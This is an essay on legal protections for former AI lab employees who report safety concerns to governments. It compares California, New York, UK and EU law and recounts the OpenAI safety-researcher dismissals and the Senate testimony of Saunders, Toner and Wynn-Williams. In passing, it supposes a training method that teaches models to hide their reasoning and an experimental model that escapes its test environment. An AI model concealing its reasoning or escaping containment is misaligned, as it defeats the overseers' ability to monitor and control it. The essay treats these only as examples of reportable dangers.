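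The researchers have never said that they were acting as whistleblowers. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, in which they wrote that their outside contacts were part of their work. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, while the company was still developing its policies for the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He said that senior people knew about this and he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's account, which did not involve an outside group, was that she had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

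OpenAI replied the next day with a public statement and an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company said there had been a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say what each person had done.

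Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin, the company had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are weak evidence against the researchers, since many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they also make the denial harder to prove.

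In their letter of 29 October, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. Until OpenAI discloses the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it fired the three for leaking or for doing their jobs under unclear rules.

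There is a reasonable case for treating disclosures to a regulator differently from disclosures to a private group, since a regulator can compel the company to respond and a private researcher may later work for a competitor. But the private group may be much better at judging the evidence. LawAI says that California's agencies need more specialised expertise to evaluate AI risks. Unless the regulator has hired outside experts, a researcher may therefore have to choose between legal protection and a recipient who can understand her evidence.

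The dismissals may also deter reports that the law protects. Korbak and co-authors wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. An employee who has just seen colleagues dismissed may not check whether the law treats reports to the attorney general differently from disclosures to METR.

### Four things a former researcher might say

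Suppose a researcher has left a large AI developer in San Francisco, where she tested models for dangerous abilities. She is still bound by a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause. An official in the California attorney general's office invites her to a voluntary meeting, where she wants to make four points.

She begins by saying that the company's published test results do not support its claim that the model is safe. The confidentiality agreement doesn't matter here because the results are public, but the non-disparagement clause does. If she reasonably believes the claim is materially misleading about a catastrophic risk, she is reporting a possible breach of SB 53, and California law gives her a good argument for protection. If she only thinks the company has been careless or too optimistic, no whistleblower law clearly protects her. So this point could be legally riskier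 than the next one, even though it reveals nothing secret.

She then tells him that the company skipped an internal test before releasing the model. This breaks the confidentiality agreement, but the laws cover this kind of report best if the company's published framework promised the test. She would then be reporting a violation, so section 1102.5 and SB 53 would both apply, though there is doubt about whether they protect people who have already left. If details of the test are trade secrets, the federal immunity covers them. If the framework had not promised the test, she would need to show a catastrophic risk. If she had worked in New York, a substantial and specific danger would be enough.

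Her third point is about a new training method, which she thinks the official should understand because it will make models improve faster. The confidentiality agreement forbids her from describing it, and trade secret law probably does too. No whistleblower law protects her, because she is not reporting a violation or an identified danger. That would change if the method were itself evidence of one, for example if the company had told the state that it did not train models to hide their reasoning and the method trained them to do so. Even then, she should disclose only as much as her report requires.

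Finally, she suggests to him that a draft rule's definition of a large developer should count the computing power used after a model's initial training. Her general professional knowledge is not confidential, so she can say this if she leaves out the company's own figures. A non-disparagement clause is hard to apply to a comment about a definition. A broad non-interference clause might be a problem if the rule would cost the company money, and no whistleblower law would protect her, since she isn't reporting anything. A lawsuit over such advice seems very unlikely, but she may still keep her examples vague.

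If the official worked for a member of Congress instead, the federal immunity would still cover trade secrets in the former employee's report of the skipped test. The California laws might not protect the report, because a congressional aide may not count as a "federal authority" or a government agency. The former employee could ask for a committee subpoena before answering. The subpoena would require her to answer questions about the skipped test, and about the training method if the committee asked.

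## Protection in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker in any industry from making a protected disclosure. This rule is simpler than California's whistleblower laws, which a former Google DeepMind researcher in London can't rely on. Her main difficulty is finding the right official to tell. The European Union has a similar rule about contracts and has opened a reporting channel specifically for AI.

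### How section 43J works

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act, published in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes a contract term void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure, but leaves the rest of the term in force. If the researcher had promised never to criticise Google, she could still make a protected report about a dangerous product, though the promise would bind her if she complained about the office food. She has to work out whether her report qualifies for protection before she makes it.

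The section applies to any agreement between a worker and her employer, including employment contracts and settlements signed on leaving. Its coverage of equity agreements may be less clear. If a British subsidiary employs her but the American parent company grants her shares, the parent could argue that the share agreement is not with her employer. A judge might reject that argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

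### Which subjects qualify

Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996), a worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

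In 2026, Parliament added sexual harassment to the subjects that a protected disclosure can cover. For AI researchers, the most important subject is danger to health or safety, because nobody needs to have broken a law and a risk to one person is enough. California's SB 53 sets a far higher threshold.

The danger must be past, present or "likely". In *Kraus v Penny* (2003), which concerned a future breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If the same reading applies to danger, a researcher who sees a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic might not be protected. Her best argument is that a company endangers people as soon as it exposes them to a serious risk, even if they are never harmed. This seems the more natural meaning of "endangered", but a tribunal might not agree.

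The Act expressly covers a failure to meet a legal obligation wherever it happens and whichever country's law applies, so a researcher in London could report a breach of SB 53 or of the EU's AI Act. This helps because Britain has few AI safety rules. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British regulation, including mandatory incident reporting, legal powers to access models, and protection for whistleblowers.

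The Act protects disclosures of information, and the courts expect them to have some factual content. "They released the model after it failed this test" would normally be specific enough, but "their safety policy is too weak" might not be. As in California, giving a mild opinion about public documents can therefore be less protected than revealing a company secret. A disclosure also does not qualify for protection if making it is a crime, which could matter to someone who worked on a classified defence contract and is bound by the Official Secrets Acts.

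### After the job ends

British law is clearer than California's about former staff. The Act's definition of a worker includes someone whose employment has ended. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal let a former employee bring a claim over punishment she said she had suffered after leaving. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), an appeal tribunal accepted that a disclosure made after the job ended could be protected. A researcher who speaks out a year after resigning can therefore still use the Act.

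Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, warns that employers can reject applicants for blowing the whistle in an earlier job. Because there are only a few leading AI labs, former staff may worry about this more than about a lawsuit.

### The list of prescribed persons

A worker can always make a protected disclosure to her employer or, when seeking advice, to a lawyer. If she wants to report to an outside body, the usual choice is a prescribed person, a regulator or other official whom the government has designated to receive reports on particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that the matter is within that body's remit and that her information is substantially true. She does not have to tell her employer first.

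As of 26 November 2025, the government's list, *Whistleblowing*, did not include the AI Security Institute or any other body concerned mainly with AI. The government added new bodies on 2 June 2026, but its update note in *Whistleblowing* did not name them. The Security Industry Authority (2026), which regulates private security firms, announced that it was one of them. There is no sign that the AI Security Institute was also added.

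The AI Security Institute is probably not a prescribed person because most prescribed persons are regulators, inspectors or investigators, and the institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the government. But its staff may understand a researcher's evidence better than anyone else in the public service. Ministers designate prescribed persons by order, so they could add the institute without a new Act of Parliament.

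Other listed bodies cover parts of the subject:

| Body | What a former lab employee could report |
|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Danger to the public arising from people's work |
| Ofcom | Problems with online services regulated under the Online Safety Act |
| Information Commissioner | Breaches of data protection law |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Sales practices that harm consumers |

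The Health and Safety Executive has the formal remit that best fits concerns about a dangerous model, but it mostly deals with factories, building sites and chemicals. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* found that the technology sector had no specific prescribed person and that people struggled to identify whom to contact. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96 percent of qualifying reports.

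A worker can still report to a body that is not on the list, but she must meet stricter conditions. She must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. The government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* sets out three further conditions, one of which must normally apply: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing; she reasonably expects her employer to punish her for reporting to either; or there is no prescribed person and she reasonably fears that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence. None of these three is necessary if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but the legislation does not define that phrase.

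### A former DeepMind researcher in London

Suppose a researcher leaves Google DeepMind with one of the old contracts, which contain a lifetime ban on criticism that staff protested against in 2026. She believes the company released a model without a promised test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that people are in danger as a result.

She could report this to the Health and Safety Executive. If she reasonably believed the facts and the danger, section 43J would void her confidentiality agreement and the ban on criticism insofar as they barred that report. However, the inspector might not know what the test measured.

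The AI Security Institute would understand the test, but to be protected when reporting to it, she would have to meet the stricter conditions. She would have met one of them if she had raised the problem with her manager before leaving. Choosing a government body with relevant expertise instead of a newspaper would help her show that the disclosure was reasonable. She would probably be protected, but a cautious lawyer could not promise it, and that uncertainty may deter someone who could face Google in court.

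Suppose she also wants to describe a new training method that will speed up progress, or to comment on a draft definition in a bill. Neither would normally be a protected disclosure, so her confidentiality agreement would still forbid her from describing the method. She could safely comment on the definition if she revealed no confidential facts, especially since Google's clause reportedly covers only public criticism.

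Concerns about how customers use a model can qualify too, even if the harm occurs abroad. Breese's *‘Nice face of the devil’* (2026) reported that Google's 2021 cloud contract with Israel barred Google from shutting down its services there or denying them to particular government entities. An employee with information that such a contract was endangering people could argue that the information concerned their health or safety. But it is hard to identify a British prescribed person responsible for that danger, so she would probably need the stricter route.

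Members of Parliament can receive protected disclosures on subjects within the prescribed persons' remits. Formal evidence to a parliamentary committee has separate, stronger protection. The Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so an English court should not let Google sue a witness over evidence that a committee has accepted. This protection covers opinions as well as reports of danger. It does not cover a witness who repeats the evidence in an interview, and an American arbitrator might not feel bound by it.

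### The November 2026 plan

On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced new limits on non-disclosure agreements (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026). From January, victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed one. Employers will also be unable to use new agreements with workers to silence people who experience or witness harassment at work. The government promised to set out next steps in 2027 on harassment outside the workplace, including for freelancers.

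Parliament had already passed the main workplace rule. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that a new section will void terms that stop a worker from disclosing harassment or discrimination, or how the employer responded to a complaint. The section will not apply to existing agreements. The government also consulted on which agreements should be exempt.

Burnham's announcement did not mention AI. The change he announced would help a lab employee who saw a manager harass a colleague, but an employee who saw a manager hide a test result would still need to make a protected disclosure. Two days after the announcement, in the lecture where she spoke up for AI insiders, Sarah Wynn-Williams urged Burnham to go further. "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," she said, according to Bot Mutiny.

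Making the workplace rule retrospective would not help AI researchers unless the government also added serious AI risks to the rule, which covers only harassment and discrimination. A researcher could then speak to the AI Security Institute without working out whether she had met the conditions for disclosure to an unlisted recipient. But if the new rule let people speak to anyone, as the plan does for victims of crime, it could also let them publish details of a model's safeguards. Banning only agreements that stop people from reporting to officials would avoid most of that problem.

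### The EU directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, public health and data protection. It covers former staff, contractors and job applicants. It does not apply in Britain, which left the EU before the deadline for putting it into national law.

Article 24 of the EU Whistleblower Directive prevents employers from using any agreement or condition of employment to waive or limit the directive's rights. The ban expressly covers arbitration agreements made before a dispute arises. Ireland already had a similar rule in its *Protected Disclosures Act 2014*, which voids any term that purports "to prohibit or restrict the making of protected disclosures". Irish law is especially relevant because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Dublin.

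Under Article 21, a person who reports in line with the directive is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. So she may hand over the result of a hidden safety test, but would find it hard to justify attaching the model's full training recipe. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking. If the company sues her for disclosing a trade secret, she can rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case.

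The directive also helps her prove retaliation. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was punishment for the report, and the employer has to prove that it acted for a different, legitimate reason.

### The AI Act and the AI Office

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. This extension has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the first duties on developers of general-purpose models (which can do many different tasks) took effect. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported a breach of those duties only if the same conduct also broke another law the directive covered, such as one on product safety. Directives work through national legislation, so a country that copied the original list of subjects into its own law may need to update that list before its courts will apply the protection without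 difficulty.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel on 24 November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a company that provides such a model. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. The system encrypts the report and gives the sender a private inbox, where officials can ask questions and give updates without learning the sender's identity.

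The company may still guess who sent a report. Reports about many other AI products, such as a recruitment tool made by a small company, should go to national authorities.

A researcher does not have to tell her employer before she uses the AI Office's reporting channel. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a useful report could lead to a fine.

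### What the EU rules leave out

The directive protects reports of breaches of listed laws, so it does not cover reports of a serious risk that involves no such breach. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable serious harm to public health or safety. A company that knows its model could help someone start an epidemic and does nothing is probably breaking that duty. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct complies with the rule's wording.

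The Act may not cover models that a company has not released, because it generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. A researcher who learned that an experimental model had escaped its test environment might therefore have no clear breach to report, particularly if the company never planned to sell that model. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive does not override rules on classified information.

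National law can fill the gap. Ireland, for example, also protects reports of danger to any individual's health or safety, much as Britain does. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also undertook not to retaliate, including by taking legal action, against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. As worded, this promise applies even if no law has been broken. However, the AI Office is mainly responsible for policing it, and a former employee could not be confident of enforcing it herself.

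### Contrasts with the United States

| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that block a report | Void for any protected disclosure | Cannot limit the directive's rights | Depends on the law and the recipient |
| Danger where no law is broken | Covered, even for one person | Not covered by the directive, though some countries add it | Covered in New York, and in California only for catastrophic risks and certain staff |
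| A first report after leaving | Covered | Covered | Covered in New York, unclear in California |
| Specialist AI recipient | None on the prescribed list as of November 2025 | AI Office | None named in the main state laws |

In SB 53, California's lawmakers tried to specify which AI disasters a protected report can cover. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that laws cover all possible risks, partly because SB 53's list restricts what people can report. Britain's general wording is closer to that advice, although Parliament wrote it in the 1990s without AI in mind. But a researcher can't look up her situation in the Act and find a clear answer, as she sometimes can in California's law.

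American law can protect whistleblowers and also pay them through SEC awards, whereas the British and EU rules described here mainly compensate people for retaliation. An award may matter to someone who expects never to work at a lab again.

The European protections are also weaker outside Europe. A former OpenAI employee in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, and the office can use it to investigate OpenAI's compliance in Europe. If OpenAI then took her to arbitration in California for breaking her confidentiality agreement, she could not count on the arbitrator to apply the EU directive.

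## Former staff who have spoken to governments

A few former insiders have spoken to officials on the record, so readers can compare what they said with what their contracts allowed. Most came from OpenAI. Sarah Wynn-Williams came from Meta and spoke about a social media company rather than an AI lab, but her case shows what can happen when a company does enforce a ban on criticism.

### William Saunders

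Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned on 15 February 2024. By the end, he was managing four people who tried to work out what happens inside language models. According to TIME, he signed the non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. When he announced his departure on the forum LessWrong, under the name William S, he described his work in some detail but gave no reason for leaving. Readers asked whether he had signed a secret agreement, and when he did not answer, they guessed that he had.

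One person suggested that OpenAI's former staff had stayed silent because there might be nothing interesting to leak. Another reasoned that if people at OpenAI thought extremely powerful AI was less than three years away, those who quit would speak up. Since they hadn't, he called the odds of such a short timeline "negligible".

On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He told the senators that he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at at least 10 percent, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. The LessWrong reader was wrong to infer from the silence that insiders didn't believe the forecast, though he may have had good reasons to doubt it himself.

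Between the post and the hearing, OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism and told Saunders that it did not intend to enforce his agreement. In June he signed the open letter on the right to warn. In August he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the exit agreement, wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Fortune (2024) reported. The remark contains no confidential information, but non-disparagement clauses forbid remarks of this kind. The legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it.

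The timing suggests that the agreement was a large part of why Saunders stayed quiet, but it does not prove it. People often say little when they first leave a job, and by the summer the scandal over OpenAI's contracts had made criticism much easier. Saunders and Kokotajlo also told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made speaking risky even without a ban on criticism.

Those agreements may explain why so little of his prepared testimony is inside information. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), about five of the roughly forty sentences depend on what he saw at OpenAI. The rest describe public events, the general risks of AI and the laws he wanted. In the most striking of the five, he said that for long periods there were vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get past access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including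 GPT-4.

That claim is specific enough for a senator to ask OpenAI about it. But Saunders did not say what the vulnerabilities were, when the company fixed them or whether anyone had used them. His contract is one possible reason. Another is that such details should not be given at a televised hearing, because they could help someone steal from the company. A closed session would have suited those questions better.

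He was a little more forthcoming when senators questioned him, in an exchange Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*. He said OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers. He also said the company often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work it could fit in, but he didn't name a model or a date.

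Saunders also described the exit agreement, including the rule against telling anyone about it. That description would have breached the terms of the leaked release. By September, the press had published those terms. According to Press Herald (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson had also told reporters that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May. That assurance was broader than the one OpenAI gave in May, which left mutual agreements in force.

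He said employees do not know which part of the government has the expertise to understand a particular problem, or whether the person they reach will be able to act on it. He asked the senators for a clear point of contact and for legal protection that also covers reports of harms that break no law.

### Helen Toner

Toner testified beside him. She sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, the month the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned. She told the senators that she had confidentiality obligations but did not describe them. She was a director rather than an employee, and directors generally owe a company a duty of confidentiality even if they have signed nothing, so her restraint may have had little to do with a contract.

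Toner draws a lesson from her time on OpenAI's board in only one sentence of her six-page prepared statement, *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024). She writes that the experience taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". The rest is policy analysis that she could have written without that experience.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, asked what she had in mind when she wrote that sentence. She gave two examples, both of which the press had already reported. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI staff had also worried that the company rushed its safety work on a later model so it could launch the model a day before a Google event. The second episode happened after she left the board.

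Senator Josh Hawley then asked her to elaborate on her public statement earlier that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said she would "to the extent that I can without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and then discussed processes that OpenAI had announced publicly. She did not explain what Altman had told the board or why it was wrong. Blumenthal had said he was "very respectful" of the limits on what she could discuss, and neither senator pressed her.

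Hawley also read out Altman's assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but that the trouble was in the details, such as whether a safety team joined a project at the start or a couple of weeks before the launch. She added that she was not referring to any specific incident at OpenAI, so her answer did not give Hawley one to investigate.

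A later deposition suggests that a former insider may say much more when the law requires it. In October 2025, Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the company's independent directors in 2023, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Kelsey Piper had believed that Sutskever was still under a mutual non-disparagement agreement. If she was right, the agreement did not keep the memo out of evidence. However, the memo entered evidence only through a private lawsuit, more than a year after the Senate had asked about the same events.

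Two other witnesses at the 2024 hearing had left large technology companies. One was Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist formerly at Google. She said she had needed to teach herself when a disclosure would count as whistleblowing and when it would break her NDA, and she wished there were an agency people could call with hypothetical questions. Toner said a potential whistleblower should not have to guess whether a safety problem had enough to do with finance to interest the SEC.

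### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the arbitrator's order

Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to 2017, and became its director of global public policy. When the company dismissed her, she signed a severance agreement that paid her $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Departing OpenAI staff, by contrast, received only equity they had already earned.

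Wynn-Williams (2026) recounts in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that her agreement banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and its officers. It exempted good-faith opinions that she gave in later jobs, but only if they were not disparaging. It sent disputes to arbitration, and Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach. She also gave up any money from any claim a government agency might bring on her behalf. She still complained to the SEC in April 2024 and to the Justice Department in March 2025.

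On 7 March 2025 Meta filed an emergency arbitration demand to stop the publication of Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*. An emergency arbitrator held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book came out. Wynn-Williams did not attend, and says Meta sent the notice to an email address she had stopped using years before. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the arbitrator ordered her the next day to stop criticising Meta and promoting the book, having found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". The order did not include the exception for professional opinions. It also did not bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

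Lawmakers in several countries had asked to talk to her about her time at the company. Her lawyers wrote that the order prevented her from answering them, according to KRDO. She asked the arbitrator to lift it, and he refused on 31 March. According to her court filing, he wrote that she "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators" in the United States and Europe, because nothing would stop those legislators or their aides from repeating her allegations in public.

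Only her side's filing quotes this passage, and the full ruling may be more qualified. But the quoted reasoning is worrying, because speaking in public is part of every legislator's job, so the same argument would bar any former employee from talking privately with any legislator. The arbitrator did have a real problem to address, since a friendly politician could help sell a book, but he could have forbidden her to ask legislators to promote it.

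The word "informal" implies that he might have treated formal testimony differently. Wynn-Williams read the order more strictly. On 9 April 2025 she told another Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on crime and counterterrorism, that the order "prohibits me from speaking with Members of Congress". Tech Policy Press reported that she had accepted an invitation to appear and said towards the end, "This may be the last time that I'm allowed to speak."

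Wynn-Williams's testimony (2025) was much more specific than anything Saunders or Toner had said. She named a secret project, Aldrin, through which Facebook had tried to enter China. She alleged that the company had built censorship tools with the Chinese Communist Party, decided to give it access to users' data, and briefed it on artificial intelligence from 2015. She said that executives had lied to Congress about some of this and that she had the documents. Meta disputes her claims, and many of them were already in her book, as Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) noted. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said the company had "tried desperately to prevent" it.

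The testimony led senators to ask Meta about its contracts as well as China. Five days later, Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about its severance and non-disparagement agreements (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Hawley later objected that the order restrained her "even if what she says is true" and that Meta did not need to win the arbitration because "the process is the punishment" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*).

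Later events give that remark some support. In March 2026 Meta asked for sanctions of $1,500 for each alleged violation at a series of public events in Britain, plus legal fees and her income from the events. At the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, she sat on a panel in silence for fear of breaking the order. Meta asked for further sanctions, citing press reports that the publicity had increased sales of her book. In the sanctions requests that her filing describes, Meta complained about festivals and conferences, not about her evidence to the Senate. This may mean Meta would rather not be seen punishing testimony, though she could not have counted on that beforehand.

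Wynn-Williams told the Senate that Meta's case against her was for hundreds of millions of dollars. At $50,000 per breach, even $200 million would take 4,000 breaches. The total therefore presumably depends on other damages or an aggressive way of counting breaches, but a small fraction of it would ruin an individual.

Meta responded that she had broken an agreement she signed in return for a large payment. Its statement to Fortune (2026) also said that her book was "riddled with false claims" and that she was using the courts to sell it. The payment is a fair objection to the memoir, because a person who takes $780,000 to keep quiet and then publishes a book has a weaker moral case than someone whose employer threatened her earned equity. But it is a poor reason to stop her from talking to legislators, who need to hear from people like her whether or not she was well paid.

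The agreement was also mutual, so Meta had promised not to disparage her either, but only Meta had obtained an order to enforce it. She complains that Meta's spokesman publicly accused her of "poor performance and toxic behavior" while the order prevented her from replying. This may matter to former OpenAI staff whose mutual agreements remained in force after 2024.

She sued in June 2026 to have the order lifted, and the two sides argued before a federal judge in August. In November she said she still could not discuss her own case.

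### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Former OpenAI staff have had more visible success with state attorneys general. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The plan would have ended the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan.

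In April 2025 more than thirty people, including several former OpenAI employees, sent the attorneys general of California and Delaware an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. One of the former employees was Page Hedley, who had advised the company on policy and ethics. The signatories asked the attorneys general to demand more information from OpenAI and to keep its nonprofit in charge. They based their argument on the nonprofit's founding documents, the company's charter and its executives' public statements, so they did not have to break a confidentiality agreement.

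A year earlier, the exit agreement would still have been an obstacle. Its exception for agency investigations might have covered a private letter to an attorney general, but it would not clearly have covered the same letter posted publicly online, with signatures and an accusation that the company was abandoning its mission.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after discussions with both attorneys general and with civic leaders. In October the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead after obtaining commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. It is hard to tell how much the former employees contributed to this, because Musk was suing over the same question, dozens of charities were campaigning on it, and the attorneys general had their own lawyers and could demand documents. Former staff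 probably contributed credibility more than information. An official could dismiss a rival's complaint about OpenAI's motives more easily than a complaint from people who had joined because of the nonprofit.

Twelve former employees offered first-hand evidence to a court that spring, when they asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They described how OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit and reassure its staff.

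The dispute over the restructuring also showed that a company may try to subpoena former employees' conversations with an advocacy group, whatever their contracts say and even if they have shared their concerns with no one else. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI had served him with a subpoena seeking, among other things, his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI had reasonable questions about its involvement.

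### What the contracts changed

All of these witnesses eventually testified despite their contracts. This is only limited reassurance, because anyone whose contract did prevent them from testifying would not be on the list. The arbitrator's order apparently did stop Wynn-Williams from talking informally with legislators, which is how a committee normally finds out whether a witness is worth calling.

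Once OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism by former staff, Saunders and others could attack the company's motives, lobby for a bill and petition attorneys general, all without revealing a secret. The duty of confidentiality remained, and Toner's reply to Hawley is the clearest example of it limiting what officials heard. It is harder to tell whether it limited Saunders's testimony, because a five-minute statement leaves little room for detail and some of the missing details would have been dangerous to publish.

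Wynn-Williams gave the most detailed evidence of the witnesses, although she was under the harshest restriction. She had already published her book and Meta was already pursuing her for it, so she had less left to lose by being specific. Toner faced no such threat, but she still worked in AI policy, where people share information only with those they expect to be discreet, and this may have made her more careful.

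The legal and financial burdens also varied greatly. Wynn-Williams has spent more than a year and a half in a legal fight, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Saunders and Toner are not known to have faced any legal action over their testimony. Someone deciding whether to accept a committee's invitation cannot tell in advance which of these experiences to expect.

There is less on record for 2026. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, addressed their public letter to the company's oversight bodies. They or others may also have briefed officials privately, but outsiders can rarely find evidence of such meetings.

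Former staff who say nothing to governments leave even less of a public record. Committees publish the names of their witnesses but not of people who declined, and a former employee who never replies to an aide's email does not have to explain why. Grassley asked OpenAI about staff who had sought permission to speak, but any answer would have left out those who never asked. Many of the hundreds of former staff who have stayed silent must have had nothing to report, or liked their old employer, so their silence alone does not show that they are hiding something.

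Saunders is unusual because he left a public record from both before and after OpenAI dropped its ban. If the company had kept the ban, he might not have testified to the Senate that September, and the senators would have had no way of knowing what he could have told them.

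## How the contracts change the advice governments receive

Contracts can distort what officials learn from former lab staff in four ways. They keep some facts from officials and soften the criticism officials do hear. They may discourage critics from taking advisory jobs. They also make silence hard to interpret, and an official may assume that a former employee who raises no concerns has none. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and there is hardly any for the effect on advisory jobs.

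### Missing facts and milder criticism

When a former employee has to leave out confidential facts, her warning tends to become general. In June 2024, as OpenAI's critics went public, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said anyone hoping for startling allegations would probably be disappointed. Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the news article about the group was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Helen Toner's more detailed account to the Senate that September was probably about the same release. A senator could use her account to ask Microsoft a precise question, but could do very little with Kokotajlo's.

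Softened criticism is harder for an official to notice than silence, because she still gets an answer. Suppose she asks a former researcher whether his old lab tests its models properly. He thinks the testing is a shambles, but he has promised not to disparage the company, so he tells her there is room for improvement. She writes down that the testing is broadly sound. He has not lied or withheld a document, and she has no reason to ask again.

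Beth Barnes of METR wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticisms of labs with anyone beyond a few people they trusted. An official can earn that trust, but it takes time, and officials change jobs often.

### Who takes the advisory jobs

A person who has signed a secret agreement with a lab may be unable to complete a conflict-of-interest form honestly without breaking the agreement. If she is scrupulous, she may turn down a government advisory job. Suppose ten former employees of a lab are suitable advisers, and three of them have serious concerns about it. If two of those three decline, the share of critics among the remaining candidates falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. The government would then get more favourable advice about the lab, even though every adviser was sincere.

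People who refuse to sign can also end up outside government, because they become known as campaigners and a minister who wants a neutral expert may look elsewhere. No former lab employee appears to have said publicly that she turned down a government post because of such a contract. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a person bound to secrecy could not easily explain her refusal.

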